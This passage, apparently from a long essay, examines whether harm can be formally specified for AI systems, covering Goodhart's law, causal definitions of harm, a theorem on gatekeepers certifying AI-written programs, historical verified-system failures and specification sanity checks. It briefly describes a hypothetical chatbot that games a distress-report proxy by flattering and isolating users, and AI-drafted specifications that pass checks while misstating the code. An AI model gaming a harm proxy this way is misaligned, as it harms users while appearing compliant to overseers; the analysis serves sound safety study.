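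Hatfield-Dodds has a more general objection. He distinguishes four levels: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each gap between them creates difficulty. A developer who proves that a system meets its specification relative to a world model has, in his words, "just moved it around a bit", because people still need convincing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. But the engineer who derived a formula for the DNA synthesizer began this way, by naming a loss and looking for its causes. The advantage of then deriving a formula is that a machine can enforce it in every case. Threat modelling and specification compete for engineers' time, but doing both makes each more useful.

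The critics' remaining points have less to do with specifications:

| Objection | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|
| Even a small AI model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to reason about (Hatfield-Dodds) | The verifier can check each output of the AI system before anyone acts on it, without proving anything about the parameters |
| Nobody can collect complete data about the starting state of a body or a society (Dickson) | A model can leave some quantities open and still give a valid upper limit on others |
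| AI will help with proofs, but probably not with models and specifications until it is superintelligent, which is too late (Dickson) | AI tools can already suggest parts of a model and find counterexamples, while humans check the result |
| A buyer cannot tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof (Dickson) | Cryptographic methods can tie a proof certificate to a particular system |

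### Protecting a system and protecting everyone else

Software is a cleaner test of the sceptics' claim because engineers can know a program's environment exactly. A programmer can prove that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions, but would find it far harder to prove that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. The specification would have to describe every way other people's systems can break, including ways nobody has discovered.

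The reverse problem, protecting a system from attack, is easier. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, a blog post, argues that verification can rule out many kinds of attack without anyone having to foresee the attacker's methods. If a proof covers every possible input, it also covers inputs that attackers have not thought of yet. The specification only has to describe what the protected system should do, which its designers know, whereas a specification of harm has to describe what should not happen to everyone else.

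Research on securing AI infrastructure falls on the easier side of this division. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises work on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. A perfectly secure data centre can still run a harmful chatbot, so even if formal methods could secure the infrastructure, it would remain an open question whether anyone can specify the harm that an AI system does to its users.

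### Goodhart's law and stand-ins for harm

A developer who cannot define harm can specify a proxy that usually accompanies it. Once a system optimises against the proxy, the proxy may stop tracking harm. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated about monetary policy in 1975.

Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot for lonely people requires that at most one conversation in a thousand lead to a report of distress. When the maker sets this limit, the existing chatbots that hurt people also attract the most reports, so reports seem a sensible measure of harm. The maker then has an AI system search for the most engaging conversation style within the limit. It may find one that flatters users and gently turns them against their friends. These users become more isolated each month but report no distress, because they enjoy every conversation. The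 chatbot meets its specification, and a proof that it does would be correct.

The danger grows with the number of styles tried, even if the specification is equally accurate. Suppose one in 10,000 of the styles that satisfy the limit does this kind of hidden damage, and that these styles are also the most engaging. A designer who tries 10 styles at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A system that tries 100,000 has a more than 99.99% chance of finding one, and will choose it because it scores best.

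One reply is that a safety specification sets a limit and doesn't ask the system to maximise anything. That helps if safety is the system's only objective, but a useful system also pursues some other goal, such as engagement, and will approach the limit whenever that advances the goal. A stricter limit helps if the stand-in for harm is merely imprecise, but not if it misses a kind of harm altogether. If harm is measured by user reports, for example, a system that leaves users isolated would meet even a limit of one in a million as long as those users file no reports.

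Supporters of formal specifications can fairly reply that training a chatbot on human ratings also relies on a stand-in for harm, and a less visible one. But writing a stand-in down doesn't make it more accurate. It helps only if people inspect it and notice what it leaves out.

### A definition of harm in terms of causes

The most direct reply to the sceptics is to define harm. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern did so in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the source of the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch. Let u(o) be the utility of outcome o for a person, and let d be the default utility. An action x harms the person if there is an alternative action x′ such that

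1. the actual outcome o is worse than the default: u(o) < d; and
2. doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′: u(o) < u(o′).

Much of the difficulty in specifying harm lies in defining "caused". Suppose Dana asks a chatbot for a crash diet and it gives her one. She follows it and ends up thinner and constantly tired. If the chatbot had refused, she would have found the same diet on a website and ended up just as tired. A simple comparison of the two outcomes therefore shows no harm, but most people would still say that the chatbot harmed her.

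The definition gives that result because it lets us hold some facts at their actual values. Let A be 1 if the chatbot provides the diet, and S be 1 if Dana looks it up elsewhere. She searches only if the chatbot refuses, so S = 1 − A, and she follows the diet if either A or S is 1. In fact, A was 1 and S was 0. To test for causation, we keep S at 0 and change A to 0. Dana then doesn't follow the diet, so by this definition the chatbot's answer caused her to follow it.

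As with the robot's cold dinner, whether it *harmed* her depends on numbers that the causal equations do not contain:

| Whose utilities | With the diet | Without the diet | Default | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her doctor's | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8, the health of a typical adult | Yes |
| Her doctor's | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5, her own health last year | No |
| Dana's | 0.9 | 0.7 | Either | No |

Dana likes being thinner and does not mind being tired. Somebody has to decide whether her judgement or her doctor's counts, and whether to compare her with other people or with her own past, and somebody has to write the equations. A modeller who left out the website, or described the alternative as "suggest a sensible diet" instead of "refuse", would be asking a different question.

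Extending a definition of harm from one person to many requires further choices. In *Quantifying Harm* (2023), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern found that the obvious method, adding up everyone's expected harm, can give answers that seem plainly wrong. For example, the total harm from a million scratches might exceed the harm of one death.

The claim that harm cannot be formalised at all is therefore too strong, because the definition is precise and handles cases that simpler ones get wrong. But it is closer to a template than a finished specification, since someone must still supply the utilities and defaults. A panel of residents and carers could perhaps agree on these for the few dozen outcomes that matter for a household robot. Nobody can list the outcomes for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about anything, let alone agree on what each person was entitled to expect.

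### A theorem about rulebooks

Some recent work claims that the obstacle is mathematical. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code alone, which ones may run. One of the gatekeeper's rules is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. The question is whether a finite rulebook could approve exactly the programs that obey. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

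- The programs are in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rule judges a program by what it visibly does.
- Every approval comes with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Under these assumptions, no such rulebook exists. The proof uses programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then perform the forbidden operation", which are safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that could certify every safe program could therefore be used to identify every computation that never ends. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do this. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, the program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742.

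Violations are easier to confirm than compliance, because a gatekeeper can run the program and wait for the forbidden operation. Two other rules require that a program's published output not depend on a secret and that a program eventually answer every request. For each of these rules, no proof system can prove every case of compliance or every violation.

A gatekeeper that runs only the programs it can certify, and whose certificates are sound, never lets an unsafe program through. The theorem does not rule this out, although the title might suggest that it does. Such a gatekeeper does refuse some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct an example for any sound rulebook. The example program searches for a certificate that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't approve this program, so the search never ends and the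 program never does harm. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

Unsafe programs get through if the gatekeeper permits every program that has not yet misbehaved. Pérez-Acle simulated this with 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps permitted about 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. But for any given test, an adversary can write a program that misbehaves only after the test ends. The Goldbach program passes a test of a million steps.

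Certification may refuse few safe programs or many. When Pérez-Acle tried sound methods on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, they certified 98.2% as safe or unsafe and were never wrong. On small finite models, a much cruder rule rejected every model that contained the forbidden operation. It admitted 72% of the safe models with three states and 47% of those with five. Neither result is a basis for predicting what would happen with the programs that AI agents write, but they suggest that the share of safe programs refused depends heavily on how good the certification method is.

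Supporters of verification usually answer results based on the halting problem by arguing that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary programs. Engineers can design programs so that a proof is easy to find, and require an untrusted AI system to supply the proof along with the program. Pérez-Acle's analysis supports this strategy. A gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The part of Linux that checks small add-on programs already works this way, and rejects even safe programs if it cannot prove them safe.

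The theorem assumes that somebody has already written the specification. The forbidden operation is a single event that everyone can recognise, and Pérez-Acle states that it is "not a model of harm". All three rules have short, exact formulas. The theorem is therefore about how hard it is to check programs against a specification, and is not evidence that harm cannot be specified.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young addresses specifications more directly, arguing that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental as well as practical limits. One result is that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces in checking what its own behaviour means are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the cases grow. However, engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems, because the cases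 that arise in practice are often much easier than the worst ones. Like Pérez-Acle's theorem, this result limits what a checker can guarantee for all cases. Dana's diet and the isolated chatbot users are stronger evidence for the sceptics, because in those cases the specification could be wrong even if the checking were perfect.

### Evidence that would count against each side

Dickson comes close to naming a test of his view. He argues that proofs that a drone cannot hurt anyone, or that a synthesizer cannot make smallpox, would be worth so much money that if they were practical, several examples would immediately come to mind, and none does. A commercial device with a proof about its effects on people that held up over years of use would therefore be evidence against him. He already expects AI to help with proofs, so better theorem proving would not weaken his case. Progress on models and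 specifications would be stronger evidence, because he doubts that AI will help much there. A reasonable trial would test whether specifications that AI systems helped to write for a physical device miss fewer hazards than those that experts write alone.

Hatfield-Dodds asks for evidence that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He supports formal verification as one method among several, so a verified controller for an electricity grid would be consistent with his position. A specification of "safe for humans" would count against it if it correctly classified new DNA sequences, including ones its writers had never seen.

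Supporters have given up on specifying harm for chatbots, which protects them from some counterevidence, but their remaining claims can still fail. They expect specifications to work where the science is solid. That expectation would be in doubt if experts kept finding serious omissions in the specifications of power grids or water systems that had passed verification. Supporters also need conservative specifications to leave a system useful. If every specification strict enough to exclude harmful DNA also stopped most vaccine research, laboratories would refuse to use them, and Tegmark and Omohundro would lose one of the barriers they hope will stop a terrorist from building a virus.

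## Verified systems that failed because the specification was wrong

Experts have written specifications for security protocols, aircraft and software libraries for decades, and some of the specifications they trusted turned out to be wrong. What a verifier proves about such a system usually has the form "if A, then P": as long as the surroundings satisfy the assumptions A, the system guarantees the property P. The proof can be valid and the system still fail people for any of these reasons:

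- *Missing property*: P leaves out something that people needed.
- *Wrong assumption*: A is false about the attackers or the surroundings.
- *Wrong threshold*: a number or cut-off in A or P is in the wrong place.
- *Changed use*: A was true where engineers first used the system, but is false where they use it now.

Verified systems also fail when the specification is correct. The proof tools may accept an invalid proof, or the fault may lie in unverified code around the verified part.

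### A protocol that assumed honest partners

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Everybody has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Alice and Bob each choose a *nonce*, a random number for use only once, and exchange three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and her nonce, encrypted for Bob.
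2. Bob sends back Alice's nonce together with his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's nonce, and only Alice could have read Bob's, so each seems to have proof of who the other is. In *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham used a formal logic to derive that Alice and Bob end up with secrets that each believes only the two of them know. They noted that they had not tried to deal with untrustworthy participants.

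Gavin Lowe showed in 1995 that a dishonest participant could impersonate another user. Suppose Alice starts a session with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Mallory decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on, so Bob thinks Alice is contacting him. Mallory can't read Bob's reply, which is encrypted for Alice, but he forwards it to her. Alice takes it for Mallory's own reply and sends Bob's nonce back, encrypted for Mallory, who uses it to finish the exchange with Bob. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can order a transfer from Alice's account.

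Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects a reply from Mallory, so she stops when she sees Bob's name.

The 1989 derivation still follows from its assumptions. The fault was in the assumption about attackers, which covered outsiders who intercept messages but not insiders who take part under their own names. That assumption may have been reasonable for a small network of colleagues in 1978, in which case part of the problem was that the protocol's use later changed.

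Wrong assumptions about a system's surroundings still cause large losses. In April 2026, attackers took $292 million from the KelpDAO bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. According to Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, every audited component on the blockchain did what its specification required, and the attackers got in through the surrounding systems. An audit is weaker than a proof of correctness, but a proof about the same components would also have left out those systems.

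### A Wi-Fi proof that left out a property

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that let eavesdroppers read traffic on such networks. They pointed out that the attack did not contradict the proof, because the key stays secret and both sides are who they claim to be.

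When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key and sends the fourth. If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third. A phone that followed the standard would then install the same key again and restart its packet counter. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

Restarting the counter is dangerous because the phone combines the key with the packet number to produce a stream of bits s, which it uses to scramble the packet. Two packets p₁ and p₂ with the same key and number get the same stream:

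c₁ = p₁ ⊕ s and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ s, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The attacker sees c₁ and c₂ in the wireless traffic. If they can guess p₁, perhaps because it is a standard web request, they can calculate p₂ without knowing the key.

The missing property was that a phone never installs the same key twice. In temporal logic it takes one line:

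□(install → ○□¬install)

where □ means "always" and ○ means "from the next step". But the model behind the proof described how the two sides agree on a key and did not cover when the phone starts to use it. Nobody could have stated the property in that model, let alone noticed that it was false. The specification and the world model had the same omission, which is what Brian Cantwell Smith had warned about in 1985.

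### A landing below the threshold

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. The crew expected a crosswind, so they approached fast and with the right wing low, but the wind had turned and was behind them.

An A320 slows down with the help of spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and thrust reversers on the engines. Using either in flight can be catastrophic. When a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in the air in 1991, all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore needed a definition of being on the ground. Common accounts of the accident give this one:

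- The spoilers may open if each main landing-gear leg carries at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers may open only if each leg carries at least 6.3 tonnes.

In Warsaw, the right wheels touched down about 770 metres along the runway and the left wheels nine seconds later, at about 1,525 metres. Until then the left leg carried no load, and the right wheels were skimming over the water and spun too slowly to meet the other condition. The aircraft had used more than half of the 2,800-metre runway before the software allowed the spoilers and reversers to open, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds longer.

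Regulators had certified the aircraft without a formal proof of this logic. The software did what its specification required, as did a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX decades later. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and listed the design of the braking systems as a contributing cause. The specification set the wrong thresholds for "on the ground", and this landing did not meet them although the aircraft was on the runway. Accepting a load on one landing-gear leg would have released the spoilers about nine seconds earlier, but any looser test also makes them more likely to open in the air. Airbus later lowered the required load. The right thresholds depend on how often each kind of mistake would happen and how many people it would kill.

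### A rocket with its predecessor's assumptions

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its navigation units ran software from Ariane 4, which converted a measure of sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion without a safeguard because their analysis correctly showed that the value could never get that high on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed about five times faster, so the value overflowed and both units shut down.

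The inquiry found that the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's flight path out of the units' requirements. The software had a good flight record and no formal proof, but a proof based on the same requirements would have relied on the same assumption about the flight path. Of the four kinds of fault, changed use is the hardest for the original authors to prevent, because someone else introduces it later. They can only document the limits of the intended deployment where the next user will look.

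### Bugs around the proof

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three distributed systems that other researchers had verified. Such systems keep many computers in agreement when some crash or messages get lost. In 2017, they reported 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and the other 11 were in the interface code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system. Fonseca's team found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

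Designs without machine-checked proofs do worse on that point. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) mentions EPaxos, a protocol that came with a formal specification and a hand proof. Other researchers found a safety bug in it several years later. Anyone writing a machine-checked proof would have had to deal with that bug, so EPaxos is evidence against informal proofs but only weak evidence about specifications.

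CompCert, a verified C compiler, shows a pattern similar to the one Fonseca and colleagues found. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces the compiler's known bugs to the specification and to parts that users must trust without proof. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints the machine instructions. None were in the verified parts, and CompCert's releases have had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

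Developers of cryptographic software argued publicly over the same distinction in 2026. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in Cryspen's libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these mixed up the byte order on some machines and caused real decryption failures in the encryption of the messaging app Signal. Another let a counter overflow so that the software reused a nonce, the mistake that the Wi-Fi attack forces phones to make.

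Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs". The firm's later post, *The Verification Facade* (2026), counts 16 vulnerabilities across six projects, including wrong formal specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (false statements that the proofs assume). Kobeissi's paper on Cryspen's verification tool, *Verification Facade* (2026), argues that the tool can also distort a program when translating it for the prover, so that the proof covers a slightly different program.

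Neither side is neutral, but both agree that much of the trouble lay outside the proofs, and Bhargavan himself had said that users must review and test the unverified code. Whether a fault is in verified or unverified code makes no difference to a Signal user whose messages fail to decrypt. The claims about wrong specifications and false proofs matter more here, though, because faults of that kind lie inside what Cryspen means by verified code.

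Proof tools have failed too. A post on kirancodes.me describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs. The tests found a buffer overflow, a common security flaw, in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the library was written. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to trust only the specification and a proof checker like this kernel.

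Specification faults are a minority of the known bugs in verified software, accounting for 3 of the 16 in the study by Fonseca and colleagues. But they can do disproportionate damage. The omission in the Wi-Fi handshake affected almost every phone and laptop that followed the standard, whereas a bug in interface code affects one program.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs used to take experts years, which kept verified software rare. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and Theorem, a verification firm, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software.

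The specifications came from those tests. A *fuzz test* is a short program that feeds random data to a library and watches for a crash. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications of roughly this form:

For every permitted input x, running the test on x does not crash.

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, puts the number of entry points covered at 239. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed the proofs. When a proof failed because the library had a bug, Claude fixed the bug and proved the new version. The work found bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

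Deriving specifications from existing fuzz tests is a sensible way to get many of them, because the tests were written by people who know each library, and hardly anyone wants a library to crash. But the specifications cover only what the tests cover, so a function that no fuzz test calls has no guarantee. A decompression library that returned the wrong file without crashing would also satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes, just as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order.

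Anthropic cautions that verified software can still have bugs, because each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with all their code linked in advance, in a simulated Linux environment. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) adds that users must also trust the formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, which themselves need checking. He would abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have developers name the properties they proved. He credits Anthropic and Theorem with being open about the limits of their work.

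### Why nobody knows the rate

Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Experts used to spend years on a proof and stake their reputations on it, and reviewers examined the specification before others built on it. Proofs now take far less time and money. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500, a job that had taken three specialists five months. In the same report, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who head the verification firm Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write the specifications can create a false sense of security.

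AI systems often write incorrect specifications, with errors that have little precedent in the older cases. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a request for a formal model of etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially a textbook specification of the protocol that etcd is based on. This specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd. The request came from a benchmark on which specifications from leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. In a separate study of graduate-level mathematics, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

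Another of their examples starts from the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A translation model wrote the claim in Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim becomes provable. Every specially trained translation model in that study made silent changes of this kind. Preconditions that no input can meet, like the one Nair and colleagues planted deliberately, therefore also occur by accident.

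These are rates for drafts on benchmarks. Nobody has a comparable figure for specifications that people rely on, because only the failures attract attention. Suppose N verified specifications are in use, a share p of them is faulty, and outsiders notice and publish a share q of the faults. The number of known failures is about N × p × q. Twenty known failures among 1,000 specifications could mean that 4% are faulty and half of the faults are published, or that 40% are faulty and 5% of the faults are published. The famous cases are consistent with both. They come largely from fields where attackers search for faults or investigators must explain a crash, so less visible harms are probably missing.

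Specification errors can also take years to find, which adds to the uncertainty. Lowe's attack came 17 years after the protocol was published, and the Wi-Fi attack came 12 years after the proof. Two years without a known failure is therefore only weak evidence that a specification is right.

Bhargavan reports that over nine years of use, the developers of the cryptographic library HACL\* twice found bugs in the mathematical specifications behind its verified code, which runs to about 245,000 lines. Users more commonly found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified interface code. Two specification bugs is a low number for such a large library, but the count comes from the developers and includes only the bugs that somebody noticed. The developers could also work from published standards for the algorithms, and no such standard exists for a definition of harm.

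Estimating how often specifications are faulty would require a register that lists them before anyone uses them, with their assumptions, intended deployment and amount of use. Developers would record every later change and whether it repaired the specification, the code or the proof tools. Independent reviewers would then examine a random sample in depth, including specifications that had never caused trouble. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, a developer would need about 300 randomly chosen specifications with no faults to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 are faulty. If the rate were 1 in 100, a sample of that size would still have no faults about 5% of the time.

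## Testing a specification before it is used

Reviewing hundreds of specifications in depth would be slow and expensive. Engineers have cheaper checks, and a computer can run most of them before anyone relies on the system. These checks matter most after a successful proof. A verifier that finds a violation can show the engineer how it happens. But Kupferman (2006) points out in *Sanity checks in formal verification* that most tools provide no further information when a proof succeeds, even though the model or the specification may contain an error.

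A small example shows what the checks can find. Suppose the specification for a self-driving car is "whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the vehicle eventually stops". In temporal logic this is

G(ahead → F stopped)

with G for "always" and F for "eventually". The engineers define *ahead* as true whenever the car's detector reports a pedestrian in its path, and *stopped* as true whenever the car's speed is zero. The rule sounds sensible, but a car that runs somebody over and stops a minute later obeys it.

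### Consistency and realizability

A specification is *consistent* if at least one course of events satisfies it. Engineers also check that at least one course of events violates it, because a specification that every course of events satisfies guarantees nothing. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls both useful sanity checks, and neither requires a finished system. The pedestrian rule passes both, because a journey without pedestrians satisfies it and a journey on which somebody steps out and the car never stops violates it.

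Suppose the engineers add a rule that the car must not stop while another vehicle is close behind:

G(close behind → ¬stopped)

The two rules are consistent, because a journey on an empty road satisfies both. But if a pedestrian steps out and a lorry follows closely from then on, one rule requires the car to stop eventually and the other forbids it from stopping at all.

*Realizability* checks for this kind of conflict. A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the surroundings do. This is stricter than consistency, which requires only one possible journey on which every rule is met. The pair of rules is not realizable. The engineers could fix this by giving one rule priority. They could also assume that no vehicle stays close behind forever, but then they would need evidence that this is true on real roads.

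Checking realizability can also reveal what else a rule requires. Suppose the engineers require the car to stop within two seconds. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs five seconds to stop from 30 m/s, so no controller can satisfy the rule at that speed if a pedestrian may appear at any time. Ignoring reaction time, a controller can satisfy it by never exceeding 12 m/s (43 km/h). The new rule therefore amounts to a speed limit, which the engineers may not have intended.

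A useless system, such as a car that never leaves the garage, can satisfy a realizable specification unless the engineers also require the car to reach its destination.

### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, perhaps because the camera lens is covered, the car satisfies the pedestrian rule no matter how it drives. In that case, engineers say the rule holds *vacuously*.

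In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman discuss a hardware rule of the same form, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system that never sends a request. They cite Ilan Beer and colleagues, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of new hardware designs, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

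To detect vacuity, a tool replaces one part of the formula at a time with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and runs the verifier again. For the pedestrian rule this gives two new formulas:

- Replacing *stopped* with "false" gives G(¬ahead), which means that the detector never reports a pedestrian.
- Replacing *ahead* with "true" gives G(F stopped), which means that the vehicle keeps stopping again and again, with or without pedestrians.

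If the system satisfies either of these, the part the tool replaced did not affect the original result. The car with the covered lens satisfies the first, and a self-driving bus that halts at every bus stop satisfies the second. The bus could drive through a crowd and still obey the pedestrian rule by halting at the next stop, so here the vacuity check reveals that the rule lacks a deadline. But the check does not flag a car that stops only for pedestrians, however late it stops.

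Vacuity checks are easy to add because each one is another run of the verifier. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial verification tools include them as a standard step, but nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks that AI agents' work must pass. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends them to formulas with deadlines, and Ball and Kupferman extend them to testing. For example, if a car encountered no pedestrians in a thousand test drives, it passed any requirement about pedestrians vacuously, and more tests may be all that is needed.

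Language models sometimes write preconditions that no input can meet, which are faults of this kind. Nair and colleagues propose testing for them directly by listing some inputs that the program must handle and counting how many the precondition accepts.

### Breaking the system on purpose

In *mutation* testing, engineers deliberately change the specification or the system and see whether the verdict changes. Vacuity checks change the specification, while other checks change the system. If a damaged system still passes, the specification does not cover whatever the engineers damaged. *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) treats both kinds of check in one theory.

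For the pedestrian rule, the results might look like this:

| Change to the car's software | Does the rule still hold? | What the engineers learn |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores every pedestrian | No | The rule requires some response |
| It waits 30 seconds before braking | Yes | The rule has no deadline |
| It accelerates towards the pedestrian, then brakes | Yes | The rule ignores what happens before the car stops |
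| It never sounds the horn | Yes | Perhaps nothing, if the rule was not meant to cover the horn |

Only a person can tell that the second and third rows show faults and the last one probably does not.

*IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, applies mutation to software that already has a proof. The tool makes the specification slightly stricter and reruns the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the program does more than the original specification required, and the developer has to decide whether the original was too weak. In the car's case, the tool might add a three-second deadline and show that the controller already meets it. The engineers would then notice that the original rule allowed any delay.

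Goldweber and colleagues change the specification rather than the program partly because specifications are shorter. A computer can also discard variants that are weaker than the original, because the old proof already covers them. A simpler check in the tool warns the developer if a specification lets the program return arbitrary values. Developers also write small proofs about concrete cases. For example, an engineer could try to prove that the pedestrian rule forbids a car from stopping after 60 seconds. The attempt would fail, and a second proof could confirm that the rule allows stopping then.

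These methods found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, with at least one bug in each system. This is strong evidence that such checks find faults that experts have missed, though it doesn't show how many remained. Mutation can also miss a mistake that the program and the specification share. If the controller really does wait 30 seconds before braking, no variant of the specification with a shorter deadline will pass, so the tool will not flag the delay.

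### Comparing two candidates

A computer can also search for cases on which two versions of a rule differ, as the AI critic did with the drafts for the household robot. Suppose the alternative to the pedestrian rule is "whenever a pedestrian is ahead, then within three seconds the vehicle stops or the pedestrian leaves its path". The search might return these cases:

| Case | Original rule | Alternative |
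|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian stays in the road and the car stops after 40 seconds | Allows it | Forbids it |
| The pedestrian steps back after one second and the car drives on without ever stopping | Forbids it | Allows it |

Most people would forbid the first case and allow the second, so the alternative is better in both. The original is too weak in the first case and too strict in the second, which a single overall score would hide. Amster and colleagues mention a recent tool, ARTEMIS, that shows users such distinguishing cases for temporal logic.

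Both rules rely on the same detector, so the search cannot reveal that both let the car hit a person the detector fails to recognise.

### How well people read specifications

All these checks eventually require a person to judge a formula, a variant or a case. Dalrymple and colleagues value written specifications partly because outsiders can read and challenge them, but experiments give reason to doubt how well people can do this.

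For Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, the question arose at a research talk about planning for robots. The speaker's introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The researchers then ran four rounds of surveys over two years. The first, with 90 students, served to collect common errors. The later rounds asked people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas:

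| Participants | Wrong answers when reading formulas | Wrong answers when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a class of 57 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

When writing formulas, people most commonly made the error of leaving out "always". In the pedestrian rule this gives ahead → F stopped, where "ahead" refers only to the first moment of the journey. If nobody is in front of the car when it sets off, the formula never requires it to stop for anyone. The formula looks almost the same as the right one, and a verifier would accept it.

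Someone checking a specification has to read the formula correctly and also judge whether it is good enough. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the second skill with 62 people, mostly from the general public, with some from formal methods research groups. Participants saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification in signal temporal logic, which can express time limits and numerical bounds. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game, whether no plan could meet it, or whether some plan could meet it and still lose. Each participant judged 30 cases, after instructions and practice questions.

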